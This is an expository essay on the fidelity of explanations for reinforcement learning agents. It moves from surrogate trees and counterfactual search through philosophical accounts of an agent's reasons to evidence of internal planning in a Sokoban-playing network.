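A surrogate can choose the same actions as the agent in most states and still earn a lower return, for at least two reasons. First, some states matter much more than others. A few wrong moves near the ground can wreck a landing even if the surrogate imitated the agent perfectly everywhere else. Second, when the surrogate is in control, its own actions determine which states it reaches. After one early mistake, it may reach states that the agent never did, for which it has no examples.

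Qian and colleagues conclude that return should be the primary measure and agreement a secondary one. That is reasonable for someone who wants a readable replacement for the agent, but for someone who wants an explanation, agreement matters more. A surrogate that earns nearly twice the agent's return must be doing something the agent doesn't do, and studying it won't reveal why the agent lands so badly.

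Agreement can also be high for trivial reasons. One of the Ms. Pac-Man agents took the same action in all 173,506 recorded states. The tree fitted to it has a single rule, which is to always take action 8, and agrees with the agent perfectly. Qian and colleagues rightly treat this case as uninformative. A milder problem arises whenever an agent strongly favours one action. If a robot drives straight ahead in 90% of states, a surrogate that never turns will agree with it in 90% of states without explaining any of its turns.

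Explanations that compress the agent more tend to score lower. *xSRL* (Shefin, Le and colleagues, 2025) summarises an agent as a graph in which each node is a group of similar states and each arrow is an action. In a navigation task with obstacles, the graphs predicted 63.4% of the agent's actions. This fell to 42.8% under an attack that forced harmful actions on the agent at risky moments. Shefin and colleagues attribute the drop to the agent becoming less consistent, but some of the actions under attack came from the attacker, so the graph describes a mixture of the agent's decisions and the attacker's. For three agents with added safety mechanisms, the graphs predicted even fewer actions, between 31.7% and 34.25%.

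They also tested the explanations on 270 people, who watched videos of the agents and then answered questions about what the agent would do in a risky state, why, and whether it would reach its goal safely. People who had the xSRL graphs answered 77.4% of questions correctly for the agents with safety mechanisms and 60.37% for the unprotected agent under attack, even though the graphs predicted the protected agents' actions less accurately. Perhaps a well-protected agent is easier to guess about. Either way, the users' success was a poor guide to how closely the graphs matched the agents, a problem Jacovi and Goldberg had warned of.

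A heat map has no agreement score until a rule turns it into a predicted action. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2020) proposed such a rule in *Reconstructing Actions To Explain Deep Reinforcement Learning*. For each feature of the screen, they find the action it contributes to most, then predict the action that comes up for the most features. Maps made by perturbing the input gave better predictions than the other kinds they tried.

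One version of the rule counts votes only from features close to the agent. Chen and colleagues had noticed that distant food in Pac-Man often received high scores, although the agent couldn't reach it for many steps, and they wanted the reconstructions to convince users. This makes plausibility a criterion again. If the network was responding to distant food, the high scores were correct, and leaving them out made the explanation less faithful. Any improvement in agreement is due to the map and the added rule together, and the rule comes from people's knowledge of the game.

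### Two robots that always agree

Jacovi and Goldberg trace the use of agreement to the assumption that two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning process. This assumption has exceptions. For example, one delivery robot might turn left at a junction whenever a green lamp is lit, and another whenever the door on the left is open. If the lamp is wired to light exactly when the door is open, the robots will make the same turns using different reasoning.

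| Lamp | Door | Robot that reads the lamp | Robot that reads the door | Occurs in the building |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lit | Open | Left | Left | Yes |
| Off | Shut | Right | Right | Yes |
| Lit | Shut | Left | Right | No |
| Off | Open | Right | Left | No |

The two robots would always make the same choices over years of deliveries. A surrogate with the single rule "left if the lamp is lit" would score 100% on both, although it is a false account of the robot that reads the door. Collecting more data from the same building wouldn't help, because every new state would match one of the first two rows.

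The electrician could quickly tell the two robots apart by disconnecting the lamp while the door is open. The robot that reads the lamp would turn right, while the one that reads the door would still turn left. If we weighted all four rows equally when computing agreement, the surrogate's score for the robot that reads the door would fall from 100% to 50%.

The result depends on which states are in $S$. Qian and colleagues fit their surrogates to the states the agent actually visits. They count this as a strength because the surrogate then reflects what the agent does. It does, but in those states the lamp and the door always go together.

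### Loss of performance

Another common test is to take away whatever the explanation picks out and see how much worse the agent does. Cheng, Yu and Xing (2025), in *A Survey on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning*, describe this as the usual way to evaluate fidelity. If $C$ is the set of features or time steps that an explanation marks as critical, the score is

$$D(C) = J(\pi) - J(\pi_{-C})$$

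where $J$ is performance and $\pi_{-C}$ is the agent with $C$ removed or disturbed. When two explanations mark equally many features, the one with the larger drop counts as the more faithful. Researchers also run the test in reverse by removing what the explanation marks as unimportant, which should make little difference.

Cheng and colleagues introduce fidelity as how closely an explanation reflects the agent's "true policy or behavior", but their score is a difference in return. The arrow that settled the robot's choice between two equally long corridors would therefore score zero. A false explanation of the same turn might cite the lift button, which the robot needs later in the trip. If the tester hides the button for the whole trip, the parcel never arrives, so this explanation gets a high score.

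The score can even be negative for a correct explanation. Cheng and colleagues describe experiments with a two-player game called You-Shall-Not-Pass, in which an opponent could mislead an agent by pretending to fall. Researchers analysed the games the agent lost, found the moments when the trick worked, and hid the opponent's behaviour from the agent at those moments. The agent then won significantly more often, even though the opponent's fall had been a large part of why the agent acted as it did.

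A better test of a decision explanation would measure the change in the action:

$$\pi(a \mid s) - \pi(a \mid s_{-C})$$

For the robot that reads the lamp, disconnecting the lamp lowers the probability of turning left from 1 to 0, whether or not the return changes. Jacovi and Goldberg report that language researchers use two measures of this kind. Comprehensiveness is how much the output changes when we remove the parts the explanation ranks highest, and sufficiency is how well those parts reproduce the output on their own.

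These measures have a weakness too, because ranking parts of the input usually assumes that each part contributes independently of the others. Suppose a robot turns left if the lamp is lit or the door is open. When both are true, hiding either one changes nothing, so a tester who hides them one at a time will conclude that neither matters, and has to hide both to see an effect. Every version of the test also needs a way to hide a feature, which raises the same difficulties as it did for Shapley values.

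#### Critical moments

Some methods pick out time steps instead of features. EDGE, which Guo and others introduced in 2021, collects many episodes and, as Cheng and colleagues describe it, fits a Gaussian process, a statistical model, to relate the steps of an episode to its reward. StateMask, from 2023, trains a second network alongside the agent to select steps at which the agent acts at random, with as little effect as possible on the final reward. Steps where the agent can act at random without hurting the reward count as non-critical.

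EDGE and StateMask identify when the agent's actions mattered. While the delivery robot waits for a lift, a random movement doesn't affect the outcome, so StateMask would mark the wait as non-critical. The robot still had some reason for turning to face the wall while it waited, but a list of critical steps doesn't include that reason. At the junction where one corridor is blocked, the list would show that the choice was important, but not whether it depended on the lamp, the door or the tape on the floor.

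These methods explain an agent's performance, so performance drop is the right test for them, and they do well on it. Cheng and colleagues report that an attacker who interferes with 10% of an agent's time steps, chosen with StateMask, can substantially reduce its reward. Engineers have also used critical states as starting points for further training. Readers go wrong only if they take a high fidelity score to mean that the method has found the agent's reasons. EDGE learns from recorded episodes, so it also can't estimate the importance of states that don't appear in them.

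### Changing the world and watching the agent

Disconnecting the lamp is an intervention on the agent's surroundings. *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (Atrey, Clary and Jensen, 2019) used similar interventions to test claims that researchers had drawn from saliency maps.

They first checked how researchers had been using the maps. Of 90 papers, 11 cited saliency maps as evidence about an agent's behaviour, making 46 claims between them. Forty of the claims offered an explanation of the behaviour, but only three came with further evidence. For one, that evidence was more saliency maps. For the other two, researchers had altered the image, for instance by adding an object, to see how the agent responded. Some claims could not be tested as stated. One was that an agent had noticed a diver but misunderstood it as an enemy, and it is hard to think of an experiment that could show an agent had not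 misunderstood something.

Atrey and colleagues recommend stating such claims in a fixed form that specifies which objects are salient, what the agent has therefore learned to represent, and what behaviour results. An experimenter can then change the objects and see whether the rest of the claim still holds.

The blurring or masking behind a saliency map is an intervention too, but it tests the network on images that the game would never draw. Atrey and colleagues instead used Toybox, a set of rewritten Atari games in which an experimenter can set the position of every object and the game then draws the new screen as usual. The experimenter still has to avoid accidentally changing other relevant things, which Atrey and colleagues call a fat-hand intervention. For example, an electrician who put out the lamp by cutting power to the whole corridor would also put out every other light that the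 robot might be using.

Atrey and colleagues' main example is Breakout, in which the player moves a paddle to bounce a ball against a wall of bricks. A hole through the wall, called a tunnel, lets the ball reach the bricks at the top. Agents often open tunnels, and people have long said that agents learn to aim at them. One of the saliency maps was bright around the tunnel. Atrey and colleagues then reflected the wall so that the tunnel was on the other side, and in another test they also reflected the ball and paddle. They also moved the bricks sideways a little at a time. The bright area did not follow the tunnel, so neither the tunnel nor its position relative to the ball and paddle could explain the original brightness.

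This is strong evidence against the claim that the agent recognises tunnels wherever they are, but not evidence that the map was wrong. If the network responds to a gap on only one side of the screen, a map that changes when the gap moves correctly shows a lopsided policy, and the mistake was to describe the bright patch as a tunnel. The experiment also compares maps only with other maps. Moving a tunnel and recording where the agent sends the ball would test more directly whether it aims at tunnels. Atrey and colleagues conclude that saliency maps are useful for generating hypotheses, which need testing by other means.

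#### Searching for the smallest change

Elashkin and Grumberg (2025), in *STACHE*, do without a map and look only at actions. Their method needs a policy that always takes the same action in the same state, and states that consist of a list of separate factors, such as a taxi's coordinates and the passenger's location. The distance between two states $s$ and $s'$ is

$$d(s, s') = \sum_{j \in N} |x_j - x'_j| + \sum_{j \in K} \mathbb{1}\{x_j \neq x'_j\}$$

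where $x_j$ is the value of factor $j$, $N$ is the set of numerical factors and $K$ the set of factors without an order, such as colours. Moving the taxi by one cell counts as one step, and so does changing the passenger's location to any other.

Elashkin and Grumberg start from the state they want to explain and check which action the policy takes in every state one step away. Wherever the action stays the same, they also check that state's neighbours. This gives them the robustness region, which is the connected set of states in which the agent takes the same action, and the minimal counterfactuals, which are the nearest states in which it takes a different one.

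They applied this to a deep Q-network at three stages of learning the Taxi game. In one state the taxi is in a corner with the passenger, and the right action is to pick the passenger up. The untrained network drives north into a wall, and small changes to the state make it switch to arbitrary actions. The fully trained network picks up the passenger, and its robustness region contains three states, which differ only in the destination. If the taxi or the passenger is somewhere else, the network drives instead. So the pick-up depends on where the taxi and the passenger are, but not on where the passenger is going.

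In another state, the taxi has to drive south to reach the passenger. The half-trained network sends it north, and its region consists of that one state, so any change to the state would alter the action. The fully trained network sends it south, and its region has grown to 125 states.

Elashkin and Grumberg interpret the three-state region as precision and the 125-state region as mastery. In a small grid game, they interpret a two-state region as brittleness, because moving the agent by one cell made it turn instead of going forward. These interpretations are sensible, but they depend on knowing what a good agent would do, because the size of the region alone doesn't distinguish precision from brittleness.

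The method would easily tell our two robots apart, provided the list of factors includes the lamp and the door separately. Changing one factor turns "lamp lit, door open" into "lamp off, door open", and only the robot that relies on the lamp then changes direction. The search also covers states that may never occur in the game. This helps it separate the effect of the lamp from that of the door, but some of the policy's actions in those states may be as arbitrary as its response to a blurred screen. The full search is practical only when the factors are few and discrete, although a shortened version stops once it has found the nearest counterfactuals.

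Elashkin and Grumberg claim "100% fidelity to the agent's actual logic". The claim holds for the agent's actions, because every entry in the explanation comes from querying the policy itself rather than a surrogate. But "logic" is too strong a word, because the method doesn't examine the network's internals. Two agents that act alike in every possible state will receive the same explanation, even if they work differently inside.

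### Whether there is one true account

Suppose a robot turns left when exactly one of two lamps is lit. It could do this by checking that at least one lamp is lit and that they are not both lit. Or it could check whether the first lamp is lit without the second, and then whether the second is lit without the first. Both procedures lead to the same action in all four possible states, so an experimenter could not find out which one the robot uses just by switching the lamps on and off and watching what the robot does.

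To find out, an experimenter would have to intervene inside the network. If the robot uses the first procedure, some part of the network should register that both lamps are lit. Switching that part on artificially when only one lamp is lit should then make the robot turn right. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who try to reverse-engineer the algorithms inside neural networks, run such tests. Later work extends them to an agent's internal plans.

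Several explanations may still pass such tests. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained networks on Boolean functions, which turn true-or-false inputs into a true-or-false output, like the rule for the two lamps. The networks were so small that the researchers could list and check every candidate explanation. They looked for circuits, meaning parts of a network that reproduce its behaviour, and for algorithms whose steps match the network's internal states under intervention.

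They found that several circuits could reproduce the same behaviour, and that a single circuit could have several interpretations. Several algorithms could also pass the causal tests for the same network, and one algorithm could match different parts of it. If a faithful explanation must be the only one that passes the tests, then on this evidence even a tiny network may not have one.

One possible reply is that some of these accounts don't conflict. If a network contains two copies of a component and either is enough, a circuit with the first copy and a circuit with the second both reproduce the behaviour. Each account is true but incomplete, and it becomes false only if someone adds that the rest of the network does nothing. This reply works less well for algorithms, because the two procedures for the lamps have different intermediate steps, and saying that the network uses both would need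 separate evidence.

Another reply is to set stricter tests for explanations. Two accounts that really differ should predict different results for some intervention, so testing more interventions should eliminate more candidates. Méloux and colleagues also refer to a framework that requires explanations to meet several complementary criteria. Stricter tests would leave fewer candidates, but might still leave more than one.

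It is also unclear how far the finding extends to the networks that control real agents. A large network has many more parts, and so many more candidate circuits, but it also does many more things, and an account that fits all of them is harder to find. Nobody can list every candidate in a network that size, so the experiment can't simply be repeated there.

Even if several accounts survive testing, they still rule out many explanations. Both procedures for the lamps depend on both lamps and not on the door, so an explanation that cites the door is false whichever procedure the network uses. If someone asks why the robot turned left, we can correctly answer under either account that exactly one lamp was lit.

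## What counts as an agent's own reason

The fact that exactly one lamp was lit explains why the robot turned left. It is harder to say whether that fact was the robot's reason for turning left, because "reason" has several senses and not all of them clearly fit a robot.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* distinguishes three kinds of reason. A normative reason counts in favour of an action, as a well-informed and impartial observer would judge it. A motivating reason is something that the person takes to favour the action and acts on. An explanatory reason helps to explain the action, and need not be normative or motivating. For example, a tax on sugary drinks may reduce child obesity, which is a normative reason for a government to introduce it. But if ministers introduce it only because they own shares in a company that sells low-sugar drinks, their motivating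 reason is the effect on their shares.

In Shakespeare's play, Othello kills Desdemona because he believes she has been unfaithful. She hasn't, so he has no normative reason to kill her. He thinks her infidelity counts in favour of killing her, although it never happened. His jealousy helps explain the murder, but he doesn't think his jealousy counts in favour of it.

Philosophers disagree about whether Othello's reason is his belief or the thing he believes. The view that reasons are mental states is called psychologism. Jonathan Dancy objects that if psychologism were true, nobody could act for a good reason. A good reason to take an umbrella is that it is raining, which is a fact about the weather, not a mental state.

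For the delivery robot, this is a choice between citing the lamp and citing the network state that registers the lamp. The choice usually makes little difference. But suppose the lamp is off and a reflection makes the network respond as if the lamp were lit. The robot turns left, and an explanation can cite only the network's state, because there is no lit lamp. Researchers who look for an agent's internal reasons look for such states, so in practice they side with psychologism.

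Philosophers also disagree about mistaken agents. In an example from Bernard Williams, a man orders a gin and tonic and receives a glass of petrol that looks like one. Some philosophers think he has a normative reason to drink it, given what he reasonably believes, and others think only the facts count. A robot is in a similar position if it still has a high value estimate for a corridor after a fire door has been installed there. Both sides can agree that the man's belief explains why he drinks.

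### Having a reason and acting on it

Suppose a human courier wants to finish early and knows that the left corridor is shorter. She would also like to say hello to a friend who works along it. She turns left. Both considerations favour the turn and she is aware of both, but she may have acted on only one.

In *Actions, Reasons, and Causes* (1963), Donald Davidson argued that the reason a person acts on is the one that causes her to act. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes such a reason, on his view, as a favourable attitude, such as a desire to finish early, paired with a belief that the action will serve it. *Dretske on how reasons explain behavior* (2010) calls the general idea the causal thesis.

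The same problem arises for a trained robot. Its network might contain accurate estimates of each corridor's length, perhaps because the critic uses them, while its policy makes it turn towards blue tape. An investigator who found the estimates could easily conclude that the robot turned left because the left corridor was shorter. That conclusion would be correct only if the estimates had caused the turn.

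Causing an action isn't enough to make something the agent's reason for it either. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) discusses a well-known case in which Louis is driving to his uncle's house to kill him. He is so nervous that he loses control of the car and runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be his uncle. Louis's plan caused his uncle's death, but he didn't run the pedestrian over to carry out the plan. Davidson therefore held that a reason must cause the action "in the right way", and philosophers have argued ever since about what that means.

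A robot could go wrong in the same way as Louis. Suppose that working out a long route heats the processor, and the heat makes a wheel slip, so the robot turns left. The calculation caused the turn, but its content made no difference, because any other calculation of the same length would have had the same effect.

The philosopher of mind Fred Dretske tried to explain how reasons could make a difference to behavior. His *Psychological vs. Biological Explanations of Behavior* (2004) distinguishes triggering causes from structuring causes. A triggering cause comes before its effect and is regularly followed by it. A structuring cause makes the triggering cause produce that effect. When someone flicks a switch and a lamp comes on, the flick is the triggering cause, and the electrician's wiring of the switch to the lamp is a structuring cause.

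In *Explaining Behavior* (1988), Dretske argued that learning can do the electrician's work. Butlin's *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals* (2022) sets out the theory as three conditions. An internal state must be correlated with some feature of the environment. The system must learn to produce a certain behaviour when in that state. And it must learn this partly because of the correlation.

Suppose a bird eats a red pellet and finds it tasty. Its visual system enters a particular state whenever a red pellet is in view. As the bird keeps eating, learning connects this state to pecking because the state correlates with red pellets. Dretske held that from then on the state represents red pellets, and the bird pecks because it thinks there is one in front of it. The state's meaning matters to the behaviour because the correlation behind that meaning helped form the connection.

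This account is promising for trained networks, since training also strengthens connections that lead to reward, but it doesn't settle which reason the robot acts on in the blue tape case. Tape and shorter corridors went together in the training building, so one internal state was correlated with both. Training connected that state to turning partly because of each correlation. The three conditions therefore allow us to describe the robot as acting on either "there is tape on the left" or "the left corridor is shorter". Moving the tape would show that the robot follows the tape, but that is a fact about how the network works now, and Dretske's conditions are about how it came to work that way.

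### Learning from consequences

Butlin thinks that Dretske's conditions are too permissive. His counterexample is AlexNet, a 2012 network that sorts pictures into 1,000 categories. It was trained on labelled pictures, and its weights were adjusted to bring its answers closer to the right labels. Some pattern of activity inside it came to be correlated with pandas, and because of that correlation, it learned to answer "panda" when the pattern occurred. AlexNet meets all three conditions, but it doesn't seem to be pursuing anything.

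He finds the missing ingredient in two features of reinforcement learning. The feedback doesn't reveal the correct output, and each output affects what the system encounters next. A system in that position has to learn which actions lead to situations where it can get more reward. To show how this happens, Butlin uses Q-learning, the method behind the deep Q-network, which adjusts its estimate for the action it has just taken in the direction of the error

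$$R + \gamma Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)$$

where $R$ is the reward it has just received, $Q(s,a)$ is its estimate for that action and $Q(s',a')$ is its estimate for the best action in the new state.

Suppose the delivery robot needs three steps to deliver a parcel worth 10 points, $\gamma$ is 0.9, all its estimates start at zero, and each update corrects the whole error. The first delivery raises the estimate for the last step to 10. On the second trip, the estimate for the middle step rises to 9, because that step leads to a state where an action worth 10 is available. On the third trip, the estimate for the first step, turning left at the junction, rises to 8.1. The robot learns to turn left because doing so leads towards the delivery, even though it never receives a reward at the junction.

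Butlin counts a system as an agent if it learns to choose its outputs by a process that is sensitive to this kind of usefulness. This includes systems that plan with a model of the environment and systems that average the total reward that followed each action. It excludes a planner whose programmers supplied the model, because the planner has learned nothing. It also excludes most systems for choosing between slot machines, because pulling one lever doesn't change the rewards available from the others.

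Butlin counts a robot as an agent even if its engineers stop its training before installing it, because its actions still result from the right kind of learning. But if the engineers use labelled examples to train a second network to imitate the first one's actions, the copy is not an agent, even if it drives identically, because its training was sensitive only to whether its outputs matched the examples.

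This makes agency depend on history, which many people will find hard to accept. Two robots with different histories but exactly the same weights would perform the same computations and respond in the same way to every intervention. Butlin considers basing agency on the reasoning that happens at the moment of action instead, but replies that this would have trouble distinguishing AlexNet from a deep Q-network, since neither does much reasoning at that moment. That is a fair reply about which systems are agents, but it is less help in explaining why one of these robots turned left, because the same process made both turn left and only its origin differs.

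### What inside the robot could be its reason

Even if a robot is an agent, we still have to work out which of the many things inside it was its reason for acting. The input features that its policy depends on are the easiest candidates to find, and they can explain why the robot turned left at this junction and right at the next one. But a feature can affect an action without being a reason for it. When Elashkin and Grumberg made small changes to the state of the taxi game, their untrained network switched to other actions. The changes caused the switch, but not because of anything the network had learned. By Dretske's conditions, the taxi's position was therefore a cause of what the network did but not yet a reason for it.

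Estimated action values can explain a choice between actions only if the agent chooses by comparing them, as a deep Q-network does. The critic's estimate can't be a trained actor-critic robot's reason for turning left, because the critic takes no part in the choice. Even when the estimates do control the robot, they are rather uninformative reasons. If a courier said she went left because left was better, we would still want to know what was better about it. The figure of 8.1 sums up many past deliveries without showing whether short distances, open doors or empty corridors made them quick.

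A predicted outcome is closer to the explanation people usually want, because it shows what the action was for. Some agents make such predictions. Butlin describes R-Max, an algorithm that keeps a table of the expected state after each action, looks ahead a fixed number of steps, and begins the most rewarding sequence of actions. A standard deep Q-network has no such table, though researchers can train one to produce maps of expected outcomes. However, an agent can predict an outcome without acting to bring it about. For example, a robot might correctly predict that turning left will set off the chime on an automatic door, but turn left for an unrelated reason.

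The last candidate is a plan or goal, which could explain a whole series of actions at once. For example, a robot turns left to get to the lift, and takes the lift to get to room 12. But a robot might compute a route just to display it on a screen, while a separate policy drives the wheels. As long as the two agreed, the displayed route would predict the robot's next turn and look exactly like its reason. Changing the route in the robot's memory would show that it wasn't, because the robot's movements would stay the same. Many people would add reward to these candidates, but it raises enough problems to need separate treatment.

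### Outcomes the agent acts for

Ward and colleagues propose a test for whether an agent acts for an outcome or merely foresees it. Roughly, an agent intends an outcome if some other action would be just as good for the agent if it were guaranteed to bring about that outcome. Suppose Bob burns down his garage to collect the insurance, knowing that the fire will also destroy Alice's car. He intends to get the money, because he wouldn't need the fire if the insurers were going to pay him anyway. He doesn't intend to destroy the car, because he would still want the fire even if something else were going to destroy the car.

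The formal version compares the agent's policy $\pi$ with an alternative $\hat{\pi}$:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum U\Big] \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_{\hat{\pi}}\Big[\sum U_{Y_{\pi|W}}\Big]$$

The left side is the total utility the agent expects from its own policy. The right side is the total utility it would expect from the alternative if, in the circumstances $W$, the outcomes $Y$ were fixed at the values its own policy would have given them. The agent intends the outcomes in $Y$ if the inequality holds but would not hold for any smaller set of outcomes or circumstances.

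When both corridors are open, the delivery robot can turn left and deliver on the third step, for a return of 8.1, or turn right and deliver on the fifth, for about 6.6. If delivery were guaranteed on the third step either way, turning right would also be worth 8.1, so when the robot turns left, it intends to deliver on the third step. If the left corridor also passes a kitchen, passing it is a side effect, because guaranteeing that the right-hand route passes a kitchen too would still leave that route worth about 6.6.

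Requiring the smallest set handles cases where a person has several reasons. Suppose Alice gives to charity to help others, to impress her friends and to reduce her tax, and none of these reasons alone would have been enough. She intends all three together. She also ends up on the charity's mailing list, but she doesn't intend that, because the inequality holds without it.

The definition covers only outcomes, which limits what it can explain. In the earlier example, the robot follows an arrow on the wall when the two corridors are equally long. Turning right is already as good as turning left, even with no outcome fixed, so the robot intends no outcome by going left rather than right. The arrow fully explains the turn but is not part of what the robot intends.

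Utility and expectations here belong to the agent's own picture of the world, which is hard to examine in a neural network, if it has one. Ward and colleagues therefore add a behavioural version, in which an experimenter guarantees an outcome and sees whether the agent changes what it does. They apply this to agents trained on CoinRun, a video game in which the coin is normally at the far right of each level. Other researchers had put the coin directly in front of one of these agents, and it carried on to the end of the level, so by this test it hadn't intended to get the coin. An agent that had trained with coins in many places did change course, so it did intend to get the coin. Strictly, the definition requires checking every minimal set of outcomes that includes getting the coin, because the agent might have wanted the coin together with something else, but Ward and colleagues admit that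 this is infeasible. The first agent's result therefore shows only that getting the coin was not a sufficient reason by itself.

They prove that the behavioural and subjective versions agree for an agent that does as well as possible under every intervention and changes its policy only when it gains by doing so. Few trained agents meet both conditions. If a colleague has already delivered the parcel and the robot hasn't been built to notice, it will still go left, so by the behavioural test it never intended to deliver anything. The test is therefore least reliable for agents that make mistakes, whose reasons people most want to know.

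Fixing an outcome can also change other things. In an example from Ward and colleagues, the language model GPT-4 translates instructions for making an explosive, but refuses when the user adds that they already know how to make it. Ward and colleagues acknowledge that their definition, applied naively, implies that GPT-4 intended the user to learn how to make the explosive. More likely, GPT-4 refused because the extra sentence made the request look more dangerous.

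None of these definitions requires an agent to plan. *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality* (2025) argues explicitly that an agent can have intent without planning. A model-free agent learns without an explicit model of how its actions change the world, and "System 1" is psychologists' name for fast, automatic thinking. The paper concedes that the idea is unintuitive, because people usually associate intent with planning and some grasp of cause and effect. Everyday habits give it some support, since someone who turns into her own street without thinking still intends to go home.

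### Whether the robot has reasons at all

Daniel Dennett held that something really has beliefs and desires if we can reliably predict what it does by treating it as rational, and nothing simpler works as well. He called this way of predicting the intentional stance. We work out what the thing ought to believe and want in its position, then predict that it will do what makes sense. He thought there was no further fact to discover inside it, and was willing to say that even a thermostat has beliefs and desires in a minimal way.

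The intentional stance is a good way to predict what a competent robot will do, but a poor way to find out what produced a particular turn. The robot that reads the lamp and the robot that reads the door behave identically in their building, so anyone taking the stance would give both the same reason, such as wanting to get through and believing that the left door is open. The stance also works worst when a robot does something stupid. Dennett advised that in such cases we stop treating the system as rational and look at how it is built.

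Other philosophers set a much higher standard. According to *Two kinds of purposive action*, someone who acts for a reason is aware of having reasons. The reasons need not be foremost in her mind, but she usually feels that her action is reasonable and knows she could explain it. *Two ways of relating to (and acting for) reasons* treats acting on reasons one takes to be one's own as the traditional case, but argues that agents can relate to their reasons in more than one way. If awareness is necessary, an ordinary trained robot's turn towards the tape has causes, but the robot has no reason of its own for turning, because it does not take the tape to favour any action.

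The accounts also disagree about simple systems. They don't all use the word "reason". Butlin writes about action, and Ward and colleagues write about intention. The table shows whether the system can act for something under each account.

| Account | Robot trained by reward, then frozen | Network trained to copy that robot's actions | Thermostat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dretske's three conditions | Yes | Yes | No, because it hasn't learned |
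| Butlin | Yes | No, because it learned only to match examples | No |
| Ward and colleagues, behavioural version | If it changes course when the outcome is fixed | Same as the original, if it responds to changes in the same way | Apparently yes |
| Dennett | Yes, if the stance predicts it well | Yes, equally | Yes, minimally |
| Awareness of reasons required | No | No | No |

Dretske would have objected to the first row. Butlin reports that Dretske called genuine artificial intelligence impossible in 1993, arguing that nothing artificial could be a product of learning. This is surprising because Dretske had already written about networks that learn.

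Part of the disagreement comes from the word "intrinsic". When Shi and colleagues wrote that their masks represent an agent's "intrinsic reasons", they seem to have meant whatever inside the agent leads to its action, rather than what makes the action succeed. In explainable reinforcement learning, an intrinsic method is one that makes the agent itself readable. Researchers also use "intrinsic reward" for a bonus that an agent generates for itself, such as one for visiting new places. Philosophers such as John Searle ask whether a machine's states have intrinsic meaning or only the meaning that people give them, as a word on a page means something only because people read it that way. Dennett denied that anything has intrinsic meaning in this sense, including us.

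A claim about intrinsic reasons, in Shi and colleagues' sense, can be true or false regardless of what Searle and Dennett conclude. If switching off one state inside a network stops the robot from turning left, that state helped to produce the turn, whether or not it has a meaning of its own.

### Plans inside a Sokoban player

The best evidence that a trained agent contains something like a plan comes from Sokoban, a puzzle game in which the player pushes boxes onto targets in a walled grid. Boxes can't be pulled, so one wrong push can make a level impossible to finish. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studies an agent called a DRC (Deep Repeated ConvLSTM), which other researchers introduced in 2019. The agent has no explicit model of the game. It has three layers of memory, each a grid the same shape as the board with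 32 numbers for each square, and it updates them three times before every move.

DRC agents had already behaved as if they planned. They played Sokoban very well, and played better with extra time to compute. But a large collection of learned rules of thumb might have produced the same behaviour. Bush and colleagues say an agent plans only if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and is influenced by them when it acts.

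They first looked for plans with linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained to read a piece of information from a network's activity. One set of probes was trained to predict, for each square, the direction from which the agent would next step onto it, or that the agent would never step onto it again. Another set did the same for the direction in which the agent would next push a box off the square. The smallest probes received only the 32 numbers in the agent's memory for a single square and had just 160 parameters, so they could do little computation of their own. These probes performed far better than probes given the game board instead of the agent's memory.

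Taken together across the board, the predictions looked like plans, with connected arrows leading from boxes to targets. The arrows spread forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. In some levels the agent first formed a short route that was blocked, then replaced it with a longer one. When the agent had to wait five steps before moving, its predictions of its own future moves became more accurate.

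So far this shows that the information is there, which would also be true of the route on the display screen. To find out whether the agent used it, Bush and colleagues changed it. A probe has a vector $w_k$ for each possible answer $k$, and they added this vector to the agent's memory $g$ at a square $(x,y)$:

$$g'_{x,y} \leftarrow g_{x,y} + w_k$$

They built levels with a short route and a long one. Without intervention, the agent took the short route. They then added the vector for "never" to squares on the short route, and the vector for the appropriate direction at the start of the long one. An intervention counted as successful only if the agent then solved the level by the long route. They tested this on 200 levels with two routes for the agent to walk and 200 with two routes for pushing a box. For comparison, they repeated the test with random vectors of similar size.

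| Layer changed | Agent's route: probe vectors | Agent's route: random vectors | Box's route: probe vectors | Box's route: random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random vectors succeeded surprisingly often, and their results varied widely between the five sets, with standard deviations of up to 38 percentage points. Perhaps almost any disturbance along the short route sometimes steers the agent away from it. The probe vectors still did much better in nearly every comparison. Their weakest result was for boxes in the first layer, where their success rate of 56.2% was not very far above the random vectors' 31.5%.

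In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) followed this up with another DRC agent and found that they could read its plans without probes. They sorted by hand the 96 channels of its memory, each of which holds one number per square. In 59 channels, which they named path channels, a high number marked a square where the agent or a box would later move in a particular direction. Erasing what the path channels had stored from earlier steps reduced the share of levels solved by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37 channels. Erasing a random 37 of the path channels, to match the size of the other group, reduced it by 41.3%.

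They also edited the channels to change the action the agent was about to take. This worked 86.3% of the time with the channels for box movements and 53.2% with those for the agent's own movements, which affect its choice only when it isn't pushing a box. It worked 99.7% of the time with a group of channels that hold only the next action.

The state with the highest success rate is therefore the least interesting one. Setting the next action inside the network is much like pressing the button for the agent, and nobody would explain a move by saying that the agent was about to make it. Whether a state is a reason can't depend only on how strongly it controls behaviour. The channels for box movements are better candidates because some of them predict moves more than ten steps ahead.

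Together, these experiments meet Davidson's demand fairly well by showing that the agent has a plan and acts as it does because of that plan. They also rule out the overheated processor, because the content of the change mattered. Adding the vector for a direction at the start of the long route helped to send the agent that way. Since the agent learned this from reward, it probably also satisfies Dretske and Butlin's conditions about learning.

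The evidence that the agent evaluates its plans was weaker at first, because Bush and colleagues mainly offered examples of it changing them. Taufeeque and colleagues found part of the mechanism. Certain weights extend a path one square at a time, forwards from a box or backwards from a target. Obstacles put negative numbers into the path channels, and the same weights carry these back along the path, erasing its last few steps so that another route can replace it. When two paths conflict, the stronger one suppresses the other. They used this understanding to get the agent, which had trained on 10 × 10 boards, to solve a 40 × 40 level by strengthening the weights by a factor of 1.4.

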